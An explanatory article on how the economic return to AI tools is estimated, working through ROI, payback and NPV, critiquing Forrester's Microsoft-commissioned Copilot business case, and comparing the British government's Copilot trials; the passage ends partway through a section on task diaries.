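# Estimating the economic returns to AI: payback periods, return on investment, and the gap between private and market-level value

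## How a return on AI is calculated

Estimates of the economic return to artificial intelligence (AI) measure, in money, what AI systems are worth to the people, firms and countries that use them. Most of these systems draft text, answer customers' questions or write computer code. Sellers publish estimates to win customers, finance directors make them before buying, and governments need them to justify public spending. Economists make them for whole economies to forecast growth. The results are hard to compare because some are payback periods in months, some are percentages and some are totals in trillions of dollars. Even two percentages for the same product can differ widely because one analyst counted staff time that the other left out.

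Firms calculate the return on chatbots much as they calculated the return on office computers in the 1980s, and the arithmetic is mostly simple.

### ROI, payback and net present value

Return on investment (ROI) expresses a gain as a share of what it cost, over a stated period:

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs

A tool that costs $100,000 and brings benefits of $150,000 over three years has a three-year ROI of 50 percent. ROI is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. *A First Encounter with Capital-Budgeting Rules* (2025), a chapter of Ivo Welch's corporate finance textbook, compares turning $5 into $10 in a year, a 100 percent return, with turning $1,000 into $1,100, a 10 percent return. Anyone who could pick just one should take the second, because it earns $100 rather than $5.

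The payback period is the time until cumulative net benefits equal the initial outlay. For yearly figures, *Capital Budgeting Methods*, a chapter of a University of Queensland textbook (2024), gives this formula:

Payback period = full years before recovery + (amount still to recover ÷ net benefit in the following year)

The fraction at the end assumes that money arrives evenly through the year.

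Neither measure, in its plain form, takes account of when the money comes. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because its owner could have invested today's dollar in the meantime. The discount rate puts a yearly percentage on that difference. For a firm, it is the return that its investors could expect from another project of similar risk. Net present value (NPV) is the sum of all future benefits minus costs, each reduced by the discount rate for arriving later:

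NPV = −C₀ + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₀ is the initial outlay, C₁ and C₂ are the net benefits in years 1 and 2, and r is the discount rate. A positive NPV means the project earns more than the money would have earned elsewhere.

The choice of discount rate matters more the later the benefits arrive. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging public spending, sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year after inflation for the first 30 years, so £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842 today. At 10 percent, which is nearer to what a firm might use, it counts as £621. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended 3 percent, which would make it £863. Cutting the rate from 3.5 to 3 percent hardly matters for software with a life of a few years. More usefully for AI, the review says the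 rate should reflect only timing and the kind of risk that depends on how society as a whole is faring. By that logic, doubt about whether staff will use a tool belongs in the estimate of benefits, where a reader can see it.

Payback and NPV can rank the same two projects in opposite orders. Suppose that each costs 100 at the start.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Payback | NPV at 10% | Three-year ROI |
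|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1.7 years | about 4 | 20% |
| Project B | 20 | 50 | 120 | 2.25 years | about 50 | 90% |

A returns 60 of its outlay of 100 in the first year and needs 40 of the second year's 60, so its payback period is about 1.7 years. B has returned 70 after two years and needs 30 of the third year's 120, so its payback period is 2.25 years. A ranks higher on payback because the measure ignores returns that arrive after the outlay is recovered, which are 90 for B and only 20 for A. Discounted at 10 percent, A's returns are worth 54.5 and 49.6 today, a total of 104.1 that barely covers the outlay. B's are worth 18.2, 41.3 and 90.2, a total of 149.7. B is worth more than A at any discount rate below about 13 percent, and above that rate A loses money. ROI depends on the period the analyst measures, and over two years B's is minus 30 percent.

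*A First Encounter with Capital-Budgeting Rules* strongly criticises payback as a way to choose between projects, but accepts that it has some uses. A small firm short of cash may need its money back soon, and a manager who promised recovery within a year should have to explain having nothing to show after three. With AI, prices and products also change so fast that a third-year return is largely guesswork. Calculating how far that return could fall before the choice of project changed is a better response than favouring quick payback. B's final return could fall from 120 to about 59 before A matched it. The UK government expects its analysts to work out such thresholds, called switching values, for any option they recommend.

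### From saved minutes to money

For an AI tool the benefits rarely arrive as cash. They start as minutes, and somebody has to turn the minutes into money. The standard chain runs like this:

Net benefit = (time saved per task × number of tasks × hourly wage × recapture rate) − (licences + usage fees + integration + training + checking)

The recapture rate is the share of saved time assumed to turn into useful work. Invented figures for a tool's first year in a firm with 100 employees illustrate the calculation.

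| Link | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved × tasks | 5 minutes × 600 tasks × 100 employees | 5,000 hours |
| Hourly wage, with other employment costs | $40 | $200,000 |
| Recapture rate | 50% | $100,000 |
| Licences | $36,000 | $64,000 |
| Usage fees | $5,000 | $59,000 |
| Integration | $25,000 | $34,000 |
| Training | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Checking | $12,000 | $10,000 |

Costs come to $90,000 and the net benefit to $10,000, an ROI of 11 percent. The payback period is about nine months if integration and training are the initial outlay and the other costs recur each year. Both figures are correct, but a seller would have reason to quote the payback period because it looks more favorable.

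The estimate of five minutes saved may come from a timed trial, computer logs or a survey of employees. With any of these methods, the analyst must assume that the tasks measured resemble those that were not. The analyst must also subtract any time added elsewhere. If a report takes five minutes less to write but a colleague needs five minutes more to read it, the firm has saved no time.

The number of tasks contains a hidden assumption about adoption, because some people with access to a tool don't use it, and others use it for only some of the tasks they could. The Government Digital Service, which runs digital projects for the British state, recommends in its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) that departments test several scenarios. Its examples include a 70 or 90 percent shift to a digital service, and AI that cuts the time for a task by 15 or 30 percent. Combining the two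 high figures gives a benefit more than two and a half times as large as combining the two low ones.

In most calculations, the wage used to value saved time is the full cost of employment, including pension contributions and payroll taxes as well as salary. Some analysts add overheads such as rent, although saving a few minutes of work does not reduce the rent. Valuing time this way assumes that an hour of work is worth what it costs. Sassone (1988), in *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems*, named this method "time savings times salary" and listed the conditions it requires. Few offices would meet all of them. Managers must allocate resources efficiently, no budget limit may hold back hiring, and the firm must already employ the right number of each kind of worker. There must also be more work of equal value to do, and employees must spread the saved time over their productive activities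 according to a particular formula.

The ROI then depends heavily on the recapture rate. With the same software, the imaginary firm's ROI is 122 percent at 100 percent recapture and minus 44 percent at 25 percent, where the tool never pays for itself. Sassone asked whether saved time has the same value if the worker spends it at the water cooler, on a bit more of everything, or on the most important work. He thought the method tended in practice to undervalue office systems, partly because a worker may be worth more than his or her pay. A recapture rate below 100 percent is therefore not necessarily cautious, though assuming 100 percent for scattered minutes is optimistic. Even time that employees use well may not show up in the accounts. The UK government separates "cash-releasing" benefits, which change what a public body earns or spends, from other benefits. Five thousand saved hours release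 cash only if the firm pays for fewer hours or sells more.

Licence costs are usually easy to estimate because the firm owes a fee per person per month, whether or not the person uses the program. Usage fees rise with the amount of work the system does, so the analyst has to forecast both volume and price. Integration means connecting the tool to the firm's own files and software, and its cost depends on the state of those files. Training takes up paid working hours. So does checking, which continues after the first month because someone must read the system's output and correct its errors. An analyst who leaves out checking assumes either that the output doesn't need it or that the estimate of time saved already accounts for it.

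ROI also depends on whether an item is counted as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. If the firm subtracts the $12,000 of checking from its benefits instead of adding it to its costs, the net gain stays the same, but the ROI at full recapture rises from 122 to 141 percent. The ROI also changes with when the firm calculates it, because a decision about what to do next should exclude sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. In the second year, having already paid for integration and training, the firm could renew the tool at an ROI of 89 percent for that year. This figure is suitable for deciding whether to renew, but not for judging whether the whole project was a good idea.

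Forecasts of all these items tend to be too optimistic. The UK government therefore requires its analysts to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates by percentages based on the errors in earlier forecasts.

### The counterfactual

The savings from an AI tool are the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can directly observe the second part, called the counterfactual. Comparing results from before and after the tool arrived can overstate the savings, because other things may have changed too. Suppose a team answered 100 letters a day before it got an AI assistant and answers 115 now. If a similar team without the assistant went from 100 to 110 over the same months because a new form had made the letters simpler, the assistant accounts for only 5 of the 15 extra letters. The UK government calls the other 10 deadweight,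 meaning outcomes that would have happened anyway.

If a firm had not bought an AI tool, it or its employees would usually have done something else. Employees might have used a free chatbot, or the firm might have fixed a slow procedure or bought a cheaper product. The return is measured against this counterfactual, so an analyst who assumes a worse one will estimate a higher return.

Digital tools make it fairly easy to build a comparison, because an employer can decide who gets access and when. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests that a department give the tool to employees chosen at random, or give it to everyone in a random order and use those still waiting as the comparison. If everyone already has access, the department can randomly pick some people for encouragement or training. It should also record exactly how the work is done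 before the tool arrives, since that is hard to reconstruct later. Without a comparison, an estimate may be impossible to refute. As Sassone pointed out, no result can disprove a forecast that a system will raise revenue by 10 percent, because its defenders can always say that revenue would otherwise have been lower.

### Worker, firm and market

A good counterfactual shows what the tool changed, but analysts must also decide whose gains and losses to count. They can do this for a worker, a firm or a whole market. For a worker, value may be time, an easier day or higher pay, and for a firm, it is extra profit. Both are private returns, meaning gains to the worker or firm that pays for or uses the tool. Market-level value is the combined gain to all buyers, sellers and workers in a market, after transfers between them cancel out.

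When workers don't use the time AI saves them, the gain goes to them and not to the firm. It is harder to see when a firm's gain isn't a gain for the market. For example, two roofing firms in a town might compete for 100 jobs a year, each worth $1,000 in profit, and win 50 each. If one buys an AI tool that sends customers a quote within the hour and then wins 60 jobs, its profit rises by $10,000, less the price of the tool. Its ROI should include that full gain, even though the other firm has lost $10,000 and the town gets the same number of roofs at the same price. Apart from some customers' pleasure at a quick reply, the gain disappears when the two firms' profits are added together. Economists call this kind of gain business stealing. If the second firm also buys the tool, each firm goes back to 50 jobs, but both now have to pay for the tool.

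A firm's ROI can also understate a tool's value to the whole market. If the tool made roofs cheaper to build, and competition forced both firms to cut their prices, neither might keep much extra profit. The gain would go to homeowners as consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Each firm's ROI could then be close to zero even though the town benefited substantially.

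A firm that uses AI to cut staff must count redundancy pay as a cost. For the market as a whole, this pay is a transfer that cancels out, because the workers receive what the firm pays. The loss to anyone who cannot find other work does not cancel out. A seller's addressable market is the yearly revenue that sellers could earn if every suitable buyer bought. It does not measure value at any of these levels, because it counts what buyers would spend rather than what they would gain.

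## A vendor-commissioned business case: Forrester's model of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, where it drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a firm's files. Microsoft began selling it to large businesses in November 2023, at a list price of $30 per user a month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription. It then paid Forrester Consulting, part of a US research firm, to estimate what Copilot was worth to a large company. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives nearly every number in the calculation, which makes it unusually useful for seeing how a vendor's business case works.

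Forrester modeled an imaginary firm, using assumptions based on interviews and a survey. It estimated benefits of $36.8 million over three years and costs of $17.1 million, for an ROI of 116 percent, with a payback period of 10 months. No company in the study reported these results.

### The evidence and the composite firm

Forrester interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations that used Copilot. It also surveyed 367 people with experience of the product at work, all managers or more senior. Microsoft supplied the names of the customers to interview but took no part in the interviews. A separate company ran the survey double-blind, which in market research usually means that respondents don't know who is paying and the client doesn't know who is answering. Microsoft reviewed and commented on the study, but Forrester kept editorial control.

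Forrester used the answers to build a "composite" firm with 25,000 employees and yearly revenue of $6.25 billion. The firm buys Copilot for 3,000 employees in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. Most survey respondents (83 percent) worked at smaller organisations, with fewer than 20,000 staff. The composite firm's size raises its estimated return because it can spread the cost of setting up Copilot over thousands of users.

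### The benefits

Forrester valued extra sales, saved time, and savings on hiring and training new staff. It then cut each figure by 10 or 15 percent to allow for risk and discounted it at 10 percent a year.

| Benefit | Calculation for year 3 | Year 3, before the cut for risk | Cut for risk | Three-year present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | $159.1 million of revenue × 7.8% margin | $12.4 million | 15% | $14.8 million |
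| Saved time | 6,700 users × 108 hours × $38 × 50% | $13.7 million | 10% | $18.8 million |
| Onboarding and staff turnover | $1.0 million + $2.4 million | $3.4 million | 15% | $3.2 million |

Before adopting Copilot, the composite firm finds 100,000 sales opportunities a year and wins 20 percent of them, with each win worth $115,000 in revenue. Forrester assumed that by year 3 Copilot would help the firm find 2.7 percent more opportunities, which would add $62.1 million in revenue. Raising the win rate to 20.5 percent would add $57.5 million, and keeping more existing customers would add $39.5 million. The total of $159.1 million is about 2.5 percent of the firm's revenue.

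Forrester counted 7.8 percent of the extra revenue as profit, because extra revenue brings extra costs. Forrester's *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft Copilot For Microsoft 365* (2024), an earlier study for Microsoft, gives that margin as the US average for all industries. An average margin probably understates the profit on one more contract, since fixed costs such as head-office rent don't rise with each sale.

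The evidence for the revenue itself is much weaker. One consulting manager estimated that Copilot had raised win rates by 1 to 5 percent, and seven survey respondents in sales reported an average of 18.1 percent more opportunities. Forrester sensibly assumed far less than 18.1 percent, but the evidence doesn't show why the figure should be 2.7 percent rather than 1 percent or zero. Some of the new contracts would also be taken from competitors.

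Saved time is the largest benefit. To avoid counting the same gain twice, Forrester left out users in sales, marketing and customer service, who make up about a third of the total. It assumed that every other user would save 9 hours a month in all three years. Interviewees said that general users typically saved 8 hours a month and very skilled ones up to 20, but these were employees' own estimates. Forrester valued an hour at $38 by dividing a yearly employment cost of $79,650 by 2,080 working hours.

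Forrester then applied a recapture rate of 50 percent, which made each saved hour worth $19 and each user's saved time worth $2,052 a year. The licence fee is $360 a year, so a user who saved just over an hour and a half a month would cover it, though not the cost of training or support.

Forrester describes the saved time as a reduction of up to 0.24 percent in the firm's operating expenses. This is misleading, because the interviewees mostly talked about staff moving to more valuable tasks, which would leave the firm's wage bill unchanged.

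The remaining benefit has two parts. New employees take 45 days to learn their jobs, and in year 3 Copilot shortens this by 11 days. Forrester valued each day saved at 30 percent of normal pay, because new hires are only 30 percent as productive as experienced staff, and then halved the result. The 30 percent figure is probably too low, because an employee who becomes fully productive a day sooner adds the missing 70 percent, not the 30 percent they were already producing.

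Forrester also assumed that staff turnover among users would fall from 20 to 19 percent by year 3, avoiding 100 departures that would have cost $23,895 each. Survey respondents believed that Copilot had reduced turnover by about a fifth, so Forrester's assumed reduction of a twentieth is much more cautious. Still, managers can't easily tell whether an employee stayed because of Copilot.

### The costs and the 10-month payback

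Licences cost the composite firm $5.7 million in present value, about a third of the total. Setup and support cost $4.4 million, mostly for ten IT employees at the start and five in each later year. Training is the largest cost, at $6.9 million, because each new user needs 10 hours of formal training and every user spends another 6 hours a year working out what Copilot can do. Comparing the benefits with the licence fees alone would give an ROI of 540 percent.

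Even the licence fee can be hard to determine. *The Copilot Investment Case*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Redress Compliance, gives the same $30 price but also lists a $99 bundle of Copilot with other products. A buyer of the bundle has to decide how much of the $99 to attribute to Copilot. Forrester included no separate cost for checking Copilot's output.

The payback period in Forrester (2025) comes from the yearly totals, which are in millions of dollars, adjusted for risk but not yet discounted.

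| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0 | 6.44 | 13.95 | 25.81 |
| Costs | 1.87 | 4.07 | 5.92 | 8.79 |
| Net benefit | −1.87 | 2.37 | 8.04 | 17.02 |
| Running total | −1.87 | 0.50 | 8.54 | 25.55 |

The firm spends $1.87 million on setup and gains a net $2.37 million in the first year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a payback period of 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months, which Forrester rounds up to 10.

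The payback is this short because Forrester counts only the setup cost as the investment. It subtracts licences, training and continuing support from each year's benefits before calculating how long the firm needs to recover that cost. ROI instead compares the net gain with all $17.1 million of costs, only 11 percent of which is setup.

Subtracting running costs in this way follows the usual definition of payback and suits a subscription that the firm can cancel. But the payback period depends on which costs the analyst treats as the outlay. If the firm counts all its first-year costs, it has to recover $5.94 million from first-year benefits of $6.44 million, which takes about 11 months. If it treats all three years of spending as one commitment, it has to recover $20.6 million, which takes about 24 months. The ROI is 116 percent in every case because the total costs and benefits don't change.

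The 10-month payback period also excludes the time before launch. Survey respondents took three months on average to deploy Copilot, but Forrester assigned all setup costs to a single moment and measured payback from then. It then spread the first year's benefits evenly over the year, although two interviewees said users needed about three months to become familiar or proficient with the tool. If the firm lost a quarter of its first-year benefits to slow learning, payback would take about 14 months. ROI would fall only to 107 percent, because most of the benefits come after the first year.

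### Testing the assumptions

Forrester published its tables, so anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the result. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps Forrester's definition of the outlay.

| Change | Three-year ROI | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116% | 10 months |
| New users need as much training as the survey found | 98% | 12 months |
| Sales, marketing and service staff save 9 hours a month like everyone else, but sales don't rise | 83% | 12 months |
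| The rollout stops at 3,000 users | 59% | 10 months |
| Recapture rate of 25% | 57% | 16 months |
| All benefits halved | 8% | 29 months |

Survey respondents reported that new users spent 9.2 hours on formal training and 11.5 hours on informal learning. Forrester rounded the formal training up to 10 hours but counted only 6 hours of informal learning. Using the survey's figures for new users adds about $1.5 million to the costs.

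Halving all the benefits has a much larger effect. The three-year benefits fall to $18.4 million while the costs stay at $17.1 million, leaving a net gain of only $1.3 million and an ROI of 8 percent. In the first year the firm gains $3.22 million from Copilot but spends $4.07 million on running it, so it recovers none of its setup cost and ends the year $2.72 million behind. It makes up $1.06 million in year 2 and the remaining $1.66 million during year 3, when the net benefit is $4.12 million, so payback takes about 29 months.

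Halving the benefits nearly triples the payback period because the costs don't fall with them. In practice, a firm that lost money in the first year could cancel its subscription or delay buying 7,000 more licences. The benefits would have to fall by about 54 percent for the NPV to reach zero. That is a comfortable margin if Forrester's estimates are roughly right, but *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) reports that a trial of Copilot in a British government department found no evidence of productivity gains.

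A finance director who counts only cash would also get a different result. They would exclude saved time and faster onboarding from the benefits and, for consistency, training hours from the costs. That leaves $16.8 million in benefits and $10.1 million in costs, an ROI of 66 percent, but nearly nine-tenths of those benefits are extra sales, for which Forrester had the least evidence.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

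Forrester was more careful than the headline figures suggest. It reduced the benefits and raised the costs by 5 or 10 percent, and without these adjustments the ROI would have been 162 percent. It valued an hour of training at the full $38 but an hour of saved time at $19. Where respondents reported very large effects, it generally used much smaller ones. It left out the value of better data security and the savings from other software and outside services that some customers no longer needed.

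Forrester also left out AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with less direction from the user, because customers had only just begun to use them. It covered Microsoft's agents in a separate study, also commissioned by Microsoft. Forrester made no claim about the ROI other organisations would achieve and strongly advised readers to put their own estimates into the model. This is good advice, and readers can follow it using the published tables.

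The risk adjustments can't make up for weak evidence, however. Forrester based them on concerns that interviewees and survey respondents raised, whereas the UK government bases its adjustments on errors in earlier forecasts. A 10 percent cut allows for users saving 8 hours a month instead of 9, but not for users badly misjudging how much time they save.

Forrester had no control group to test this, so it relied on managers' impressions of how work had changed since Copilot arrived. Many of those managers had probably supported buying it. Microsoft chose which customers to put forward for interview and had little reason to suggest disappointed ones. The survey also asked people to judge a product their own organisation had adopted, though it did not depend on Microsoft's list.

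Forrester's baseline also favours Copilot. Forrester compared Copilot with manual work and traditional office tools, yet 71 percent of survey respondents said their organisations had cut back on or stopped using other writing assistants. Forrester also describes employees' use of public chatbots at work as a security risk that Copilot reduces. Employees who used these tools were already saving some time with AI, and Forrester's figures don't separate that saving from what Copilot added.

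Much of the ROI comes from expanding the rollout each year. The composite firm's ROI is 5 percent over one year, 66 percent over two, and 116 percent over three, and about 65 percent of the NPV comes from year 3 alone. By then the firm has more than three times as many users as in year 1, and Forrester also assumed larger gains per user in sales and staff retention.

These later figures had to be forecasts, because Copilot had been on general sale for only 16 months when the study appeared and no ordinary customer had used it for two years. A growing rollout also assumes the tool succeeds, since a firm unhappy with 3,000 licences would be unlikely to buy 10,000. If the composite firm stopped at 3,000 users, with the same gains each year and unchanged support costs, its three-year ROI would be 59 percent.

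### The 2024 projections

Forrester had made similar projections for Microsoft in 2024. In April of that year, Forrester (2024) modelled the same firm of 25,000 people with the same rollout and projected an ROI of 112, 281 or 457 percent, depending on how far Copilot transformed the business. It interviewed eight representatives of organisations in an early-access programme, who had not paid for their licences, and surveyed 351 people whose companies were only considering such tools. In April 2026, Forrester published another projection for Microsoft, *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft AI Solutions* (2026), written for retailers and consumer goods firms.

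The 2025 study, which drew on customers with more experience, estimated benefits of $36.8 million, close to the $36.0 million in the lowest of these projections. The two studies agree less closely on where the benefits come from. The estimate for extra sales nearly doubled, from $7.5 million to $14.8 million, while the estimate for more efficient operations fell by about a third. The benefits also arrive later in the 2024 projection, so its payback period would be about 17 months by the method Forrester used in 2025, even though the two NPVs are almost the same.

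Microsoft used the range of 112 to 457 percent in its advertising. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a decision by the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, lists the range among several claims that Microsoft had dropped by the end of the inquiry, so the watchdog didn't rule on it. The watchdog also examined a claim that up to 75 percent of users said they were more productive with Copilot. *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), from the watchdog's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, explains that the evidence showed users perceived themselves as productive but didn't support an objective claim. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations. Forrester's figure of 9 hours a month is open to the same objection about perceived productivity.

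For small businesses, Forrester's *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft 365 Copilot For SMB* (2024) projected an ROI of 132 percent in the lowest case, 243 percent in the middle case and 353 percent in the highest. The composite company has 200 employees and revenue of $35 million, and it expands from 25 Copilot users in the first year to 72 in the third. Forrester interviewed 12 people at seven businesses and surveyed 266 decision-makers at organisations that were using or considering generative AI. Many of the survey questions asked about effects that respondents had "experienced or expected", so the answers combine reported results with expectations.

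Costs are $271,000 in all three cases, so the cases differ only in their assumed benefits. More than half of the gap between the lowest and highest cases comes from sales, which rise by 2 percent in the lowest case and 6 percent in the highest by year 3. Even the lowest case is optimistic. Forrester assumed that 25 users would cut the firm's expenses by 0.55 percent in the first year, or about $7,000 per user. The comparable figure in the 2025 study is about $2,000, although the small-firm estimate also includes savings on suppliers, contractors and other software.

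This is why the most cautious result for a small firm, 132 percent, exceeds the 116 percent that Forrester later estimated for a large one. The 353 percent figure is also for small businesses, but EPC Group's *Microsoft Copilot ROI Calculator for Enterprise*, a consultancy's page for large companies, presents it as "Forrester-Validated ROI" for Copilot, with a break-even time of six to eight months.

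## Minutes saved in government offices: the British Copilot trials

Forrester's business case depended most on saved time, and its figure of 9 hours a month came from the impressions of users and managers. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations the same product for a three-month trial. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial. Two of the organisations also studied their own staff. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), and the Department for Business and Trade published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

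| | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| People who took part in the main survey | 7,115 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 users |
| Method | Users estimated their daily saving | Regression comparing users with non-users | One-week task diaries |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

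Both departments took part in the wider trial, so the three sets of results overlap. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate trials would be.

### Users' own estimates

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts assigned each user the midpoint of their band, or 60 minutes for the top band. The average was 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days over a working year. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17 percent noticed no clear saving.

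Counting the top band as 60 minutes is cautious, since everyone in it claimed more than that. But the trial had no comparison group, so users had to guess how long the same work would have taken without Copilot. About 82 percent of them didn't want to go back to working without it, which gave them a reason to give high estimates of the time saved.

Survey respondents appear to have used Copilot more than licence holders in general. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used it, while Microsoft's usage data show that about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive licence holders saved no time, the average saving per licence would be closer to 21 minutes than 26. The lower figure is the relevant one for a department that pays for every licence.

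The Government Digital Service advised reading its estimate alongside other research, and said it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions asked Copilot users and non-users how much time they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and scheduling meetings. If Copilot saves time, users should report spending less time on these tasks than non-users. The department chose this comparison so that people would not have to imagine a day without Copilot.

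Licences had gone to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues, on a first-come, first-served basis. For its comparison group, the department drew a random sample of staff without licences, with a similar mix of grades and business areas. Users reported 10 minutes less than non-users, but the two groups might have differed even without Copilot. The department therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant. In simplified form, the equation is:

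Minutes on tasks = α + β × licence + γ₁ × grade + γ₂ × age + … + error

The licence variable is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else, so the coefficient β is the difference in minutes between a user and a non-user of the same grade, age and so on. A negative β means users spend less time on the tasks, and the department reported the size of that reduction as the saving. It used seemingly unrelated regression, which estimates the equation together with similar ones for job satisfaction and quality of work. This can make the estimates more precise, but it can't correct for differences between users and non-users that the survey didn't measure.

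The estimated saving stayed between 10 and 12 minutes as the department added controls for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health. When it also controlled for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 22). The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance because they enjoy refining an email, so comparing them with less keen colleagues would hide part of the time Copilot saved.

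This is plausible, but it means that nearly half of the 19 minutes depends on one survey question. The Department for Work and Pensions asked it after the trial had begun, so users had to remember how interested they had been before. If a good experience with Copilot led them to exaggerate, the regression matched them with non-users who had actually been more interested than they were, and the estimate is probably too high. The adjustment was also large, because users and non-users differed far more in their initial interest than in grade, age or job. The department acknowledges that users may have misremembered and that unmeasured differences, such as motivation, could remain.

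The survey also asked users directly how much time they saved. About 30 percent said more than an hour a day, 33 percent said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27 percent said less than 30 minutes. Averaging those answers with the Government Digital Service's method gives about 37 minutes a day. The same trial therefore gives an estimate of 37 minutes from users' guesses, 19 from the full regression, and 10 from the plain difference between groups.

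It is unclear whether 19 minutes is the saving for a whole day. The department presents it as the daily total, but defined the measure as an average across eight tasks. It estimated savings of 26 minutes on searching for information, 25 on emails, and less on the others, down to 9 on meeting notes. These figures average 19 minutes but add up to 155, and a saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to reconcile with what users said when asked directly.

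It also recorded each answer at the bottom of its time band, so 15 to 30 minutes became 15, which adds further uncertainty. Rounding down avoids overstating any single answer, but the estimate is the difference between two groups' answers, so rounding both down could make it too large or too small.

Of the users who saved time, 89 percent said they spent it on other work. This figure can't serve as a recapture rate, because it counts people rather than minutes and respondents could choose several answers. The comparison is also out of date, because in April 2025, after the surveys, the department gave all staff a free version of Copilot that lacks access to departmental data. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a licence now should count only what it saves beyond the free version.

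### Task diaries and wasted effort

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 percent of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked them to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The response rate was 32 percent. Volunteers were roughly twice as likely as randomly chosen staff to return a diary.

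Simply subtracting the time taken from the estimated time without Copilot would credit the tool with savings on work that nobody used or needed. The department corrected for this in four steps:

1. Subtract the time taken with Copilot from the estimated time without it.
2. If the person did not use the output, replace the saving with a loss equal to the time taken.
3. If the person did the task only because Copilot was available, record the time taken as a loss in the same way.
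4. Average the results for each type of task.

Suppose an analyst spends one hour using Copilot to make a chart that would have taken three hours by hand. The first step gives a saving of two hours. If the analyst throws the chart away, or would never have made it without Copilot, the correction subtracts the full three hours the chart would have taken by hand, leaving a loss of one hour.

| Task | Hours saved, uncorrected | After correcting for unused outputs | After also correcting for new tasks |
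|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

For data analysis, most of the fall comes from tasks staff would not otherwise have done. For images, the larger part comes from pictures staff didn't use. The figure for drafting hardly changes, because staff mostly had to write those documents anyway and used what Copilot produced. The image figures come from only 22 diary entries and the data analysis figures from about 48.

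The correction cuts the average saving across nearly all the recorded tasks from about 63 minutes per task to about 27. Spread over 300 people and five working days, the total saving falls from almost an hour per person per day to roughly 25 minutes. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes in the wider trial, which made no such correction. The match may well be a coincidence, and the Department for Business and Trade warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments.

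To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do short invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A colleague scored the results out of 5 without knowing which ones involved Copilot.

| Task | People with and without Copilot | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 3 and 3 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |
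| PowerPoint slide | 3 and 3 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising two reports | 3 and 2 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 3 and 2 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 |

In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries show a saving for data analysis even after correction. Copilot users summarised in less than a third of the time and produced better results. In PowerPoint, they finished more than seven minutes sooner, but someone would have had to correct their slides, so the timing alone does not show how much time Copilot saved. Each group had only two or three people, so one slow or inexperienced person could account for much of any difference, and the department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries.

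The department says it lacked "robust evidence to suggest that time savings are leading to improved productivity". It adds that measuring productivity was not a key aim, so it had collected little data that could have shown a gain. Six colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement, but they could easily have missed one of this size. The evaluation's summary leaves out the word "robust" and the caveat, which makes the finding sound more negative than it is.

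### Are new tasks worthless?

Correcting for unused outputs is mostly sensible, because a discarded draft saves no time. The correction may be too large when someone gave up on Copilot and finished the job by hand. If the diary entry includes the hours of manual work, the correction counts those hours as a loss too.

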